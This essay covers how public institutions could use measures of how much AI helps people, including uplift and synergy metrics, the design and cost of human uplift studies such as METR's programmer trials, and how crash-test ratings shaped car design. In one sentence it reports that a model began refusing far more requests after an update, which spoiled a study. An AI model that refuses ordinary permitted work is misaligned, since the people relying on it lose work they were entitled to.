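# How public institutions could make measures of AI assistance count

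## What assistive metrics measure, and what makes a metric count

An assistive metric compares how well people do a task with an AI system and without it. Most well-known measures of AI progress are instead autonomy benchmarks, which score an AI system working without human help, for example by the number of tasks it solves or the length of task it can complete. A typical autonomy benchmark for programming gives a model a few hundred software bugs, tests each fix and reports the percentage that pass. No programmer takes part, so the result does not show whether a programmer would work better with the model than without it.

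Developers work toward the scores that other people look at. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) treats benchmark design as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party sets a reward and another decides where to put its effort. On this view, whoever decides how much each test item adds to the total also influences what developers find worth improving. Andreas Haupt argues on a Stanford Digital Economy Lab project page, *AI should not be an imitation game*, that if researchers measure how models perform on human tasks, they will improve the models at those tasks and not at working with humans. His argument is plausible, but he offers no measurement of the effect.

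An assistive metric has no such influence until somebody attaches a consequence to it. A lever is a power that an institution already has and can use to attach one, such as buying, testing, funding, awarding or standardising.

### Uplift and synergy

"Better with AI" can mean uplift or synergy. Uplift is the performance of people with AI minus the performance of comparable people without it. Researchers estimate it with human uplift studies, which are experiments, usually randomised, that give only some participants access to an AI system. Synergy, which can be negative, is the performance of the human-AI team minus that of the human or the AI alone, whichever is better.

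Uplift can be large even when synergy is zero or negative. A weak chess player who takes advice from a strong engine will play far better than before, but the engine would have played at least as well without the player. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) classified 84 groups of chess studies in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* and point out that evaluations showing improved human performance do not by themselves establish synergy.

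Some measures sound assistive but don't measure how much AI helps people. *JobBench* selects tasks that professionals say they want to hand over to AI, which is a humane way to choose tasks, but it is still an autonomy benchmark because it scores agents on doing those tasks. The Anthropic Economic Index, a report series on how people use Anthropic's models, classed 52% of tasks as augmenting human work in a recent edition, up from 47% in 2025. That figure describes how people use the models but doesn't measure how much better they did as a result.

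### The centaur production function

A centaur evaluation is a test in which a person and an AI system solve a task together under a stated interface, budget and scoring rule. (Chess players call a human paired with an engine a centaur.) The Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises such a test with a formula from economics, where a production function relates output to the capital and labour that go into it:

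Y = fᵢ(K, L)

Here i labels the AI system, and K is its budget of computing power or of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. L is minutes of human time, and Y is the result on the task. People alone score fᵢ(0, L), the system alone scores fᵢ(K, 0), and the team scores fᵢ(K, L). An autonomy benchmark measures only fᵢ(K, 0), so it cannot show what happens when a person works with the system, no matter how many tasks it contains.

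The two differences defined above become:

- Uplift = fᵢ(K, L) − fᵢ(0, L)
- Synergy = fᵢ(K, L) − max{fᵢ(0, L), fᵢ(K, 0)}

The lab's page uses "uplift" for both the human's gain from the AI and the AI's gain from the human. Synergy is the smaller of those two gains, so it is the harder test to pass.

The function's marginal values are ∂fᵢ/∂L, the change in the result from one more minute of human time, and ∂fᵢ/∂K, the change from one more token. A manager would want these values when deciding how much human time to use. An organisation that values a point of performance at v and pays a wage of w per minute should add human time for as long as v · ∂fᵢ/∂L exceeds w. Marginal values are harder to obtain than a single score because estimating a slope takes results at several budgets. Rankings can also depend on the budget, since a system that comes first with ten minutes of human help may not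 come first with an hour.

### Two invented systems

Suppose people working alone score 60 on some task, and that two AI systems give the results below. All the numbers are invented.

| | Alone | With a person | Uplift | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 70 | 82 | 22 | 12 |
| System B | 85 | 78 | 18 | −7 |

An autonomy benchmark ranks B first, by 15 points. Uplift and synergy both rank A first.

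A person can make B worse by overruling it when it is right. A memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, describes a case from Air Combat Evolution, a US military research programme on autonomous air combat. Expert test pilots could override the software, and often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics.

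An obvious objection to ranking A first is that a buyer could use B alone. That gives 85, more than any other arrangement in the table, and takes no staff time.

On these numbers the objection is correct. Synergy compares A's team score with A's solo score, and a buyer who can have B has no reason to care about that comparison. A developer could also raise synergy by making the system worse on its own. If A scored 60 alone and still 82 with a person, its synergy would rise from 12 to 22 without benefiting anyone. Weakening the system's solo performance would not raise uplift, though a tester can inflate uplift by recruiting weaker participants.

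Experimental evidence supports this objection. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared teams with people alone and AI alone. According to MIT Sloan, the 370 results showed that teams often fell short on decision tasks and did more promisingly on creative ones. When the AI alone did better than people alone, as in spotting fake reviews, giving a person the final decision made results worse. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current systems. But stronger systems outperform people more often, and teams did badly in the cases where the AI was better.

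The assistive ranking matters when a person has to take part, either because the law requires a human decision or because somebody must answer for the outcome. The choice is then between 82 and 78, and a buyer who followed the autonomy benchmark would pick the wrong system. The ranking may also matter to a government that cares about what developers build next as well as what it can buy this year. Such a government might want systems that raise the value of human work, for the sake of wages or oversight. That is a political aim, and a metric cannot justify it.

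*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) looked for reversals like the one between A and B in seven work tasks. Each model did the task itself in one condition, and in the other wrote guidance for a weaker language model, which then did the task. A panel of language models judged the results. The two rankings were only modestly correlated, and in five of the seven tasks the model that did best on its own was not the best assistant. On three tasks the unaided worker outranked every assisted one, and only one model's guidance beat no guidance on average. The study shows that doing a task and helping with it are separate abilities in these models, but it did not test whether the same reversals would occur with human workers.

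### Two proposals, and whom they address

In two position papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading research conference, researchers ask the field to change what it measures. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, introduced the centaur evaluation, in which humans and AI systems work together. They argue that testing AI without humans directs research toward replacing people, and that including humans would direct it toward augmenting them. Such tests would also directly measure whether a system is helpful or interpretable, which a score for unaided answers cannot capture. In a lay summary, they add that people choosing between AI systems need to know which one is good for their task, and that the way to find out is to let many people do the task with each system.

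Their design requires a tester to state three things: who the humans are and what training they get, what the human and the model can each see and do, and how scoring treats the result and the time and tokens used. Records of the interaction are optional. A tester can open an existing benchmark to human-AI teams, which is easier, or build tasks for teams from the start, which may better reflect real work.

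Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, reach a similar conclusion by a somewhat different route. Haupt and Brynjolfsson, as they read them, want an economy in which human labour stays relevant. Kulveit and colleagues share that concern, but they also think team evaluation would foster abilities that current tests undervalue, such as asking a good question, admitting uncertainty or helping the user to learn. They do not want to abandon autonomy benchmarks. They propose three tiers:

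1. Standalone benchmarks, which are fast and cheap, for basic screening.
2. Surrogates for team evaluation, in which simulated users stand in for people, for quick work on the design of collaboration.
3. Evaluation with real participants, for systems close to deployment or to establish a first baseline in a new field.

The most common complaint is that human studies are slow, costly and noisy. The tiers address this by reserving them for the cases that most need them. Kulveit and colleagues also sketch a first benchmark, in which developers would work on real software issues under four conditions: human alone, AI alone, the two working together live, and the two working in turns. Besides issues resolved and time taken, the test would record whether participants were right to accept or overrule the AI's suggestions, and how well they solved fresh problems unaided before and after the session.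 That last measure is a good idea because uplift during a session could otherwise hide a loss of skill.

A harder problem is that there are several kinds of collaboration. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, and suggest that testers weight the metrics differently for, say, live co-writing than for supervising a system that makes its own decisions. This is sensible for researchers, but an institution must have someone choose the weights before it can use the score to decide anything, and a developer who dislikes the result can dispute that choice.

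Parts of the programme already exist. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark built on real freelance jobs, cites the centaur proposal in arguing for human involvement. *CentaurEval* (2025) compares people, models and teams on coding problems. Its 45 problem templates are meant to be unsolvable by either people or models alone. Twelve of its 15 best performers reported relying on the AI for high-level strategy. This selection of problems makes the benchmark well suited to comparing ways of collaborating, but it can't show how often collaboration helps because it leaves out every task a model can do by itself. The benchmark will also need replacing as models improve.

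In their abstract, Haupt and Brynjolfsson address their call for wider change to "the machine learning community". Their project page lists three channels for running the tests (crowd work, comparisons inside deployed products and competition platforms) and gives no task to any public body. Kulveit and colleagues call upon "the reader" to publish records of human-AI work, build shared test platforms, report collaborative metrics beside solo ones and invest in simulated users, which are jobs for researchers and AI companies. They describe benchmarks as a lever for shifting incentives, but a benchmark has little effect on incentives if nobody has to run or read it.

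Economists who do address governments tend to recommend policies without specifying how to measure assistance. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) recommends directed grants, competitive prizes and tax changes, but The Hamilton Project's summary of these recommendations includes no measure of assistance. Brynjolfsson himself helped organise the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement signed by sixteen Nobel laureates. Its three points, reprinted in the commentary *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions*, call for incentives, guardrails and institutions, but name no metric either.

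There are exceptions. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder, supports a project by Brynjolfsson to develop metrics of AI-augmented labour and turn the findings into policy recommendations. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends that a specific buyer, the US Department of Defense, evaluate human-AI teams and measure users' trust in the systems it plans to adopt. Its recommendation on teams does not include a scoring rule for them.

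### Three strengths of adoption

Institutions can adopt a metric more or less forcefully. The mildest form is disclosure, which requires a developer to publish the score. B's developer would have to print 78 next to 85, and any further effect would depend on whether customers read the figure and cared.

A stronger form makes the score a condition of entry, so that a system below a threshold cannot be sold or cannot compete for a contract. The effect then depends largely on the threshold. A minimum uplift of 15 points would admit both A and B and give neither developer a reason to improve, while a minimum of 20 would exclude B.

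In the strongest form, each extra point on the score improves the chance of winning a contract, a grant or a prize. Even then, the solo score can outweigh the team score. Suppose a buyer gives a weight of w to the solo score and 1 − w to the team score. A's total is 82 − 12w and B's is 78 + 7w, so A wins only if w is below 4/19, or about 21%. A buyer who weighted the two scores equally would still buy B.

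The defence memo proposes milder versions of the two stronger forms. Vendors would have to take part in benchmarking before an award, but would not have to reach a minimum score for teamwork. Workshops would encourage procurement officers to use the results when choosing a winner.

Some of the authority for going further may already exist. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that current law on performance measurement, evidence-based policymaking and procurement supplies a mandate for more rigorous evaluation of AI in general. Five kinds of institution could use such powers for assistive metrics in particular:

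- Government buyers can make uplift an evaluation factor, which is a criterion, stated in a call for bids, by which a public buyer scores competing offers.
- AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can run human uplift studies and publish the results.
- Research funders can pay for team evaluations, or make a grant conditional on them.
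- Prize organisers can reward the best human-AI team, or the system that helps people most, where they might have rewarded the best unaided system.
- Standards bodies can agree on a method of testing, which laws and contracts can then require.

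## What it takes to measure assistance reliably

Before a public body can pay for assistance, it needs a number that a losing bidder cannot easily discredit. The standard way to get one is a human uplift study. The tester recruits participants, gives a random half the AI system, and holds the interface and training constant. Graders score the work without knowing who had the AI, and the tester compares the two groups.

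Medical researchers have run trials like this for decades, but AI makes several of the steps harder. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running such studies on language models, in fields such as biosecurity, education and software. One of them pointed out that the control group in an AI trial can open a chatbot in another browser tab, whereas the control group in a drug trial probably can't get the drug.

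### Running the study

The participants should resemble the people who will use the system, but those people are often expensive to recruit. One practitioner wanted to study legal work but settled for law students because practising lawyers cost too much. A court that bought software based on that study would be assuming that lawyers gain as much as students do. Participants' skill with AI also matters. A practitioner at an AI company expected complete beginners to gain little from a system, but to gain more after six months of practice. The tester can measure this skill beforehand and balance the groups on it, or train everyone to a common level.

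The tester can randomise people or tasks. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, randomised tasks. They recruited 16 programmers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and asked each for a list of real tasks that needed doing. The programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. Only then did a simulated coin flip decide whether they could use AI on it. This order matters because a programmer who already knows whether AI is allowed may pick a different task or divide it up differently. Some earlier studies counted lines of code or submitted changes, but AI can increase both without more work getting done.

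Next, the tester has to specify which tools each group can use. Becker and colleagues let programmers use any AI tool, or none, on the AI tasks. Most used Cursor, a code editor for which the researchers provided subscriptions and live training. On the other tasks, programmers could use search engines but not chatbots or AI autocompletion. The comparison therefore measures the value of having access to AI, including times when a programmer sensibly chooses not to use it.

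The system also has to stay the same for the length of the study. Paskov and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who saw a model start to refuse far more requests after an update and could no longer get the earlier version. Only the developer can guarantee a fixed version. A university has little power to demand that guarantee, but a government can require it in a contract.

Participants in the control group may also secretly use a chatbot. If a fifth of them use a comparable one and gain as much from it as the AI group does, the measured uplift is four-fifths of the true uplift, and the study needs about 56% more participants to detect it. Testers can lend out restricted laptops or block websites. They can also offer an amnesty afterwards, letting participants confess without penalty and dropping their data.

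Participants know whether they are using AI, so their expectations of it may account for part of any effect. Graders don't need to know who used it. *CentaurEval*, the coding benchmark for human-AI teams, uses hidden software tests instead of graders to determine whether a program passes. Becker and colleagues measured how long programmers took, using times the programmers reported themselves. Screen recordings let the researchers check who had used AI, and another programmer usually reviewed the finished code.

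The last step is the comparison. Becker and colleagues expressed it as a percentage change in average time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A value of −50% would mean that AI halved the time. Over 246 tasks, S was +19%, so the programmers took 19% longer with AI. They had forecast a saving of 24%, and afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. Economists had forecast a saving of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. The researchers examined 21 features of the set-up that might explain the slowdown, and found evidence for five, evidence against six and nothing clear about the other ten. They do not claim the result holds for other kinds of work or later tools, but the gap between what the programmers believed and what was measured is a good reason not to measure uplift by asking users how much the AI helped.

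### Adding the AI system's own score

An estimate of synergy also requires the AI system's score without a person. In the *CentaurEval* experiment, each of the 45 participants did two tasks with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and two without it. The experiment also tested Copilot without participants, first unattended and then with a researcher who could clear procedural failures but not give hints.

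| Condition | Tasks passed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot unattended | 0.67% | 0.23–1.94% |
| Copilot, procedural failures cleared | 2.89% | 1.70–4.88% |
| Person alone | 18.89% | 12.1–28.2% |
| Person with Copilot | 31.11% | 22.5–41.3% |

Uplift and synergy are the same here, about 12 points, because people alone did better than Copilot alone. That was nearly certain because the designers kept a problem only if a baseline model solved at most 5% of its variants and other leading models at most 10% each. The participants were students and recent graduates who all used coding agents regularly, and the models dated from July 2025 or earlier.

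Because of that selection, the experiment does not overturn Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that human-AI teams often do worse than the better partner working alone. A tester would have to sample ordinary work to check whether that finding holds for current systems.

### How many participants

People using the same tool perform differently, and this variation can hide a real effect or make one appear where there is none. A common standard for limiting both errors is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. Such a study wrongly reports an effect about one time in twenty when the AI makes no difference, and detects a real effect of the size it was designed to detect four times in five.

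Let d be the effect divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Each arm of the trial (the group with AI or the group without) then needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16/d²

people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 2 is there because both group averages are uncertain. Since d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the study.

| Effect (d) | People per arm | People in both arms | Illustrative cost |
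|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16 | 32 | $32,000 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 128 | $128,000 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 800 | $800,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 3,200 | $3.2 million |

The costs assume $1,000 per participant. That covers $600 for four hours at $150 an hour, the rate Becker and colleagues paid, and a guess of $400 for recruitment, training and scoring. Less specialised participants would cost less, but the ratios between the rows would stay the same.

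Most existing studies are small by this standard. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A study with 110 people in two equal arms can reliably detect only effects of about 0.54 standard deviations or more. That is enough to find out whether a system helps a great deal, but a buyer will usually want to know about smaller effects too.

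Testers need fewer people if each person works both with and without the AI. If a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, detecting an effect size of 0.2 takes about 200 people in total, compared with 800 in separate groups. *CentaurEval* used this design. Detecting its 12-point gap would have taken about 200 people per arm if each had done a single task, but the gap was statistically significant with 45 people. However, people carry over what they learn from one condition to the other, so testers have to vary the order and use fresh tasks.

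### Why ranking two systems costs so much more

The invented Systems A and B had uplifts of 22 and 18 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, each uplift is about one standard deviation, and 20 people per arm are enough to show that either system helps. That costs $40,000. But A and B differ by only 4 points, or 0.2 standard deviations, so showing that A helps more than B takes 400 people per arm and costs $800,000.

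Even this assumes that the tester randomises people directly between A and B. If each vendor instead brings its own study with its own control group, the comparison involves four uncertain averages rather than two, so it needs twice as many people per arm in twice as many arms, or 3,200 people in total. And if the vendors recruited different sorts of people, a larger sample will not correct for that. A buyer who wants a ranking should put all the bids into one study.

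Five bids make ten pairs to compare, which raises the chance of a false positive. The simplest correction is to test each pair at the 0.5% level. Detecting a difference of 0.2 in any given pair then takes about 670 people per arm, or some 3,300 people and $3.3 million in total.

Using a pass mark instead is often no cheaper. If the minimum uplift were 20 points, A would pass and B would fail, but each is only 2 points from the line, so establishing which side a system is on takes 1,600 people per arm. The institution could make the test cheaper by setting the pass mark well away from most products' scores, but the mark would then separate few of them.

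These costs also recur. A tester can rerun an autonomy benchmark on a new model immediately. For an uplift study, one practitioner told Paskov and colleagues, "You'd have to recruit a new group of participants". Results also go out of date. A trial of AI assistance for novices in biology ran in mid-2025 and appeared in February 2026, when the models it described were at least half a year old. People who have had another six months of practice with AI will also get different results from the same system. An institution would therefore have to put an expiry date on each score. If it tested A and B twice a year, the $800,000 would become $1.6 million a year.

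### When nobody wants to be in the control group

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reported that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even on half of their tasks. The trial had 57 participants, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

In the first trial, the 95% interval around the 19% slowdown ran from +2% to +39%. In the second, the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%), and the new recruits took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both of these intervals include zero. The new recruits' interval implies a standard error of about 6 points, so a trial with that precision could reliably detect only changes of about 17% or more.

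METR calls these figures very weak evidence, mostly because programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had done this. One admitted to avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another completed none of the tasks for which the coin flip had ruled out AI. Some ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long each job took. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimate, and that the pay cut contributed to the problem but did not cause most of it.

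This bias will make the best tools look worse than they are, because people are least willing to give up the tools that help them most. An agency that paid for each point of measured uplift would therefore underpay for the systems it most wanted.

METR lists several possible remedies. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more people to comply. Assigning a fixed task would stop programmers from holding tasks back. Randomising by person rather than by task would also stop this, but programmers facing weeks without AI are even more likely to decline, and the design has less statistical power.

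A tester can also drop the no-AI group. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. All had eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model). Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A pilot on one task is weak evidence about other work. The design suits a buyer who has already decided to buy a system and wants to know which is better, but it doesn't measure whether either is better than no AI.

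Measuring synergy is another way around the problem when the AI alone is clearly better than people alone. The tester then compares the team with the AI, and can run the AI by itself as often as necessary to estimate its average precisely. Because only the team's average remains uncertain, the study needs no control group and only about 8/d² people, or 200 for an effect of 0.2. But synergy is never larger than uplift, so the effect to detect may well be smaller.

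### How a vendor could inflate the score

Once money depends on uplift, a vendor who runs the study can raise the figure without improving the product. The easiest way is to choose weak participants. Becker and colleagues report that earlier research tends to find that AI tools help less experienced workers more. The vendor therefore gains most from participants who are bad at the job but practised with the tool. Suppose A's vendor finds people who score 45 alone and 75 with A. The uplift rises from 22 points to 30, although these teams score lower with A than the original ones, which scored 82. The institution can guard against this by recruiting participants from the staff who will use the system, and by publishing both groups' scores along with the difference.

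A vendor can also give the control group poor tools. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that some control groups have only basic internet search, while others can consult human experts or use other software. One noted that programmers already had autocompletion before Copilot, so uplift always depends on what the tool is compared with. The buyer should therefore name the tools staff use today in the call for bids and require that the control group have them, including any chatbot. A new product may then show little uplift, but the result will better reflect what it would add to the tools staff already have.

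Choosing the tasks is perhaps the most powerful way to skew a measurement. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI sped up programmers by 56%, but the task was to write a very basic web server, which is unlike most programming and probably resembles much of the model's training data. A buyer can draw tasks at random from its own recent work and keep them secret until the test. In *CentaurEval*, software also gives each problem new parameters, names and background, which should make memorised answers less useful. Many practitioners would like shared libraries of standard tasks, which would cut costs. But vendors could train on a public library, and Paskov and colleagues warn that researchers might settle on what is measurable over what is meaningful.

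A vendor with a useless product can also run many studies and publish the best. Each has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the vendor's favour, so twenty studies have about a 40% chance of producing at least one. The remedy is to count only studies the vendor registered before they began, and to require publication whatever the result. A vendor might also test a more expensive configuration than the one it sells, so the contract should identify the version and settings. These checks are easier when the institution runs the study itself, but then it has to pay for it.

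### Cheaper substitutes

Surveys cost much less than trials. When METR (2026) asked people how much AI increased the value of their work, they estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. METR tentatively doubts the size of these estimates. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, possibly because they had in mind the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured.

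Records of people's work with AI are another source of evidence. METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its technical staff to estimate that a coding agent had cut the time for the tasks they gave it by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on the gain in productivity, because a tenfold time saving on some tasks does not make someone ten times as productive overall.

Simulated users are the most ambitious substitute. A language model plays the person who works with the system, so a tester can run thousands of sessions without recruiting anybody. Kulveit and colleagues accept that current simulations probably understate people's biases, fatigue, emotions and variety, and recommend using them mainly for quick screening. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues would use AI agents in pilot runs to find loopholes and badly designed tasks before real participants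 arrive. Both uses are sensible because a mistake at that stage does little harm.

Awarding a contract based on tests with simulated users would be much riskier. More sessions reduce random error, but not the error caused by differences between the simulation and people. If the simulation misjudges the gap between two systems by 0.1 standard deviations, it will still do so after a million sessions. In the extreme case, a simulated user accepts every suggestion, so the team score equals the AI's solo score, the assistive metric becomes an autonomy benchmark again, and System B wins. A vendor could also tune its product to a known simulation.

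To justify using simulated users to rank AI systems, a tester would have to rank a range of systems with both real and simulated users and check that the rankings agree. This check requires the same large human studies that simulation would replace. Simulation would still save money if one check covered many products, but the tester would have to repeat the check as systems and users changed.

A government buyer's one cheap source of real participants is its own staff. Organisations seldom give new software to everyone at once, and a practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that researchers make too little use of these staggered rollouts. If an agency randomly chooses which offices get a system first, the remaining offices form a control group for a few months, and nobody has to give up a tool they already have. Colleagues in the same office tend to resemble one another, so 400 people in four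 offices provide much less information than 400 people chosen separately. The results come too late for the original purchase, but the agency could use them to decide whether to renew the contract.

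## How public ratings changed what carmakers built

The effect of published scores on products is easier to study in the car industry than in AI. Carmakers have worked under such scores since the late 1970s, and researchers have studied two kinds closely. Cars became stronger after crash-test ratings appeared, and fair evidence suggests that the ratings caused part of the improvement. In Europe, official figures for fuel use and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions improved much faster than actual fuel use and emissions on the road.

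### From crash test to showroom

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began testing cars under its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) in 1979. Every car already had to meet a legal minimum for crash protection. NHTSA ran its NCAP crash tests 5 mph faster than the legally required tests to reveal differences between cars, according to GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005), an audit for the US Congress. In the frontal test, a car hits a solid wall at 35 mph, dummies record the forces that occupants would experience, and NHTSA converts the readings into a rating of one to five stars.

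Most of the publicity for NHTSA's crash-test results came from outside the agency. *Consumer Reports* and *The Car Book* used the results in their own ratings and reached more people than NHTSA did. Carmakers told GAO that the results had become an important marketing tool, and many advertised five-star ratings on television, on radio and in print.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a private body that US car insurers fund, added its own frontal test in 1995. Only 40% of the car's width strikes the barrier, and IIHS rates the result good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Insurers pay for injuries, so they gain from safer cars whether or not buyers read the ratings.

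Some buyers seem to read crash test ratings. IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013) describes surveys of 206 Volvo dealers and 275 Subaru dealers after one model of each make had earned a good rating in a new test. The dealers reported more interest in both cars over the following weeks. This is weak evidence because it relies on what dealers said, and IIHS was asking about its own ratings.

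### Did the ratings cause safer cars?

Whether cars with better scores protect people better is a separate question from whether publishing the scores led carmakers to build better cars, and the two are easy to confuse.

*Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* (Kahane, 1994), written for NHTSA, tested whether cars with better crash-test scores protected their drivers better. Comparing death rates by model would have misled Kahane because some models attract reckless drivers, so he used 396 fatal head-on collisions in which both drivers wore belts and NHTSA had tested both models. Since both cars were in the same crash, it hardly matters which driver had been more careful beforehand. He calculated the expected number of driver deaths in each group of cars from the cars' weights and the drivers' age and sex, and compared it with the actual number.

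In 125 of these collisions, the dummy in one model had recorded a chest acceleration above 56 g (56 times the acceleration of gravity) and the dummy in the other had recorded 56 g or less. Among drivers of the high-reading cars, 80 died and the formula predicted 68.2. Among drivers of the low-reading cars, 74 died and the formula predicted 77.6. The reduction in risk is

1 − (74 ÷ 80) / (77.6 ÷ 68.2) = 19%

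Kahane picked 56 g because it gave the largest difference for a sample of about that size, so the 19% figure is probably a little high. But the scores clearly reflected real differences in safety, since many other cut-offs also gave significant results, and a composite of the head, chest and leg readings showed a reduction of 20 to 25%.

The IIHS test also passes this check, though the estimate is less precise. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* put the odds of a driver's death in a head-on crash about 74% lower in a car rated good than in one rated poor, with confidence limits from 28% to 91%. IIHS (2025) now gives a figure of 46% for a head-on crash between similar vehicles.

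It is harder to show that publication changed the designs. Belted drivers' risk of dying in a head-on collision fell by 20 to 25% between model years 1979 and 1991, and the largest falls came just after 1982, when test scores also improved sharply. But new technology or the ordinary safety rules could have produced both changes, and Kahane says his study cannot show how much of the fall NCAP caused. In *Highway Safety* (1995), GAO likewise believed that makers' efforts to score well had improved safety overall, but would not state with certainty that the tests were a cause.

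Sheehan-Connor (2022) has better evidence, from the IIHS tests. He used the year of each model's redesign. Makers can act on a crash test mainly when they redesign a car, so if the tests matter, models redesigned after the programme began should be safer than models with older designs. He concludes that makers responded by producing safer vehicles and that consumers bought more of the highly rated ones. His lower-bound estimate of the benefit is $3,000 per vehicle.

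### Stronger on one side

IIHS introduced a harder test in 2012. By then virtually all cars earned good ratings in the 1995 test, yet people still died in frontal crashes. In about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of these well-rated cars, only a front corner of the car hit something, such as a tree or another vehicle. The new small-overlap test reproduces these crashes by driving a quarter of the car's width into a rigid barrier at 40 mph, so the impact largely misses the car's main front structure. IIHS ran the test only on the driver's side, because every car has a driver and the passenger seat is often empty.

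Carmakers responded quickly. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles within about four years. Nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating.

IIHS then took seven small SUVs with good ratings on the driver's side and crashed them on the passenger's side. One would have earned a good rating, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the poor one, a 2015 Toyota RAV4, the structure pushed in up to 13 inches further on the passenger's side than it had on the driver's, and the door came open. The RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue visibly had different structures on the two sides. Two other models looked the same on both sides but also did substantially worse on the passenger's side, probably because of hidden differences in the thickness or type of material.

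This is some of the best evidence that a test shapes a design, because the two sides of one car share a maker, a model year and a budget. The comparison isn't perfect, since a maker might protect the driver first even without a test, and the steering wheel and pedals add some bracing. But IIHS also repeated its older 40% test on the passenger's side of the RAV4, and the car did about as well there as on the driver's side. Countries that drive on the left run that older test on the other side of the car, so a maker that sells worldwide has to pass it on both. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, which it had run only on the driver's side, and the RAV4 was strong only on that side.

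IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles sooner, and drivers did get the protection, so it would be unfair to call this cheating. But carmakers had built what the test measured, and front-seat passengers had to wait for the same protection.

IIHS responded by adding a passenger-side rating in 2017. FenderBender's *Crash tests reveal range of problems for midsize SUVs* reports that some 2018 models still had serious deficiencies in their airbags, belts and structure on that side. By March 2023, virtually every vehicle tested earned a good rating on both sides, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). In 2012, about 10% had earned a good rating on the driver's side, and 40% had been rated poor.

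Drivers of vehicles rated good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor. Federal records don't identify small-overlap crashes, so the researchers had to include every frontal crash, and the effect in small-overlap crashes alone is likely much larger. Drivers of vehicles rated acceptable were 11% less likely to die than those in vehicles rated poor. Makers that worked to move from acceptable to good may therefore have gained a better rating but little additional safety, at least as far as these data can show.

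### When everybody gets five stars

NCAP's ratings stopped distinguishing one car from another. Over 95% of NHTSA's crash tests in 2004 resulted in four or five stars. Carmakers then had little to gain from further safety improvements, and buyers could learn little from the ratings.

A high star rating also didn't always mean a car was safe. In its side test, NHTSA struck each car with a barrier about the size and weight of a compact car, and did not count head injuries toward the stars. IIHS used a taller barrier, shaped like the front of an SUV. GAO found that NHTSA had given four or five stars to 21 of 27 vehicles that IIHS rated poor in its side test. Both organisations measured carefully, but only the IIHS barrier represented the SUVs, pickups and minivans that had become common since NCAP began.

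The frontal test may even have done some harm. A heavy vehicle has more energy to absorb than a light one when it hits a wall, and some experts told GAO that makers had stiffened their large vehicles to score well. A stiffer truck is more dangerous to a small car it hits, but the stars measured only how well the tested vehicle protected the people inside it.

NHTSA is slower than IIHS to change its tests. It normally asks for public comment on a proposal, whereas IIHS can decide by itself. In 2022, for example, IIHS revised its 1995 test by adding a dummy of a small woman in the back seat. The Consumer Federation of America (2019) still complained of NCAP "starflation" fourteen years after GAO's audit. The carmakers' lobby also wants an update, in *Vehicle safety is changing. NHTSA's NCAP should too* (Bozzella, 2025).

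### Lower emissions in the laboratory

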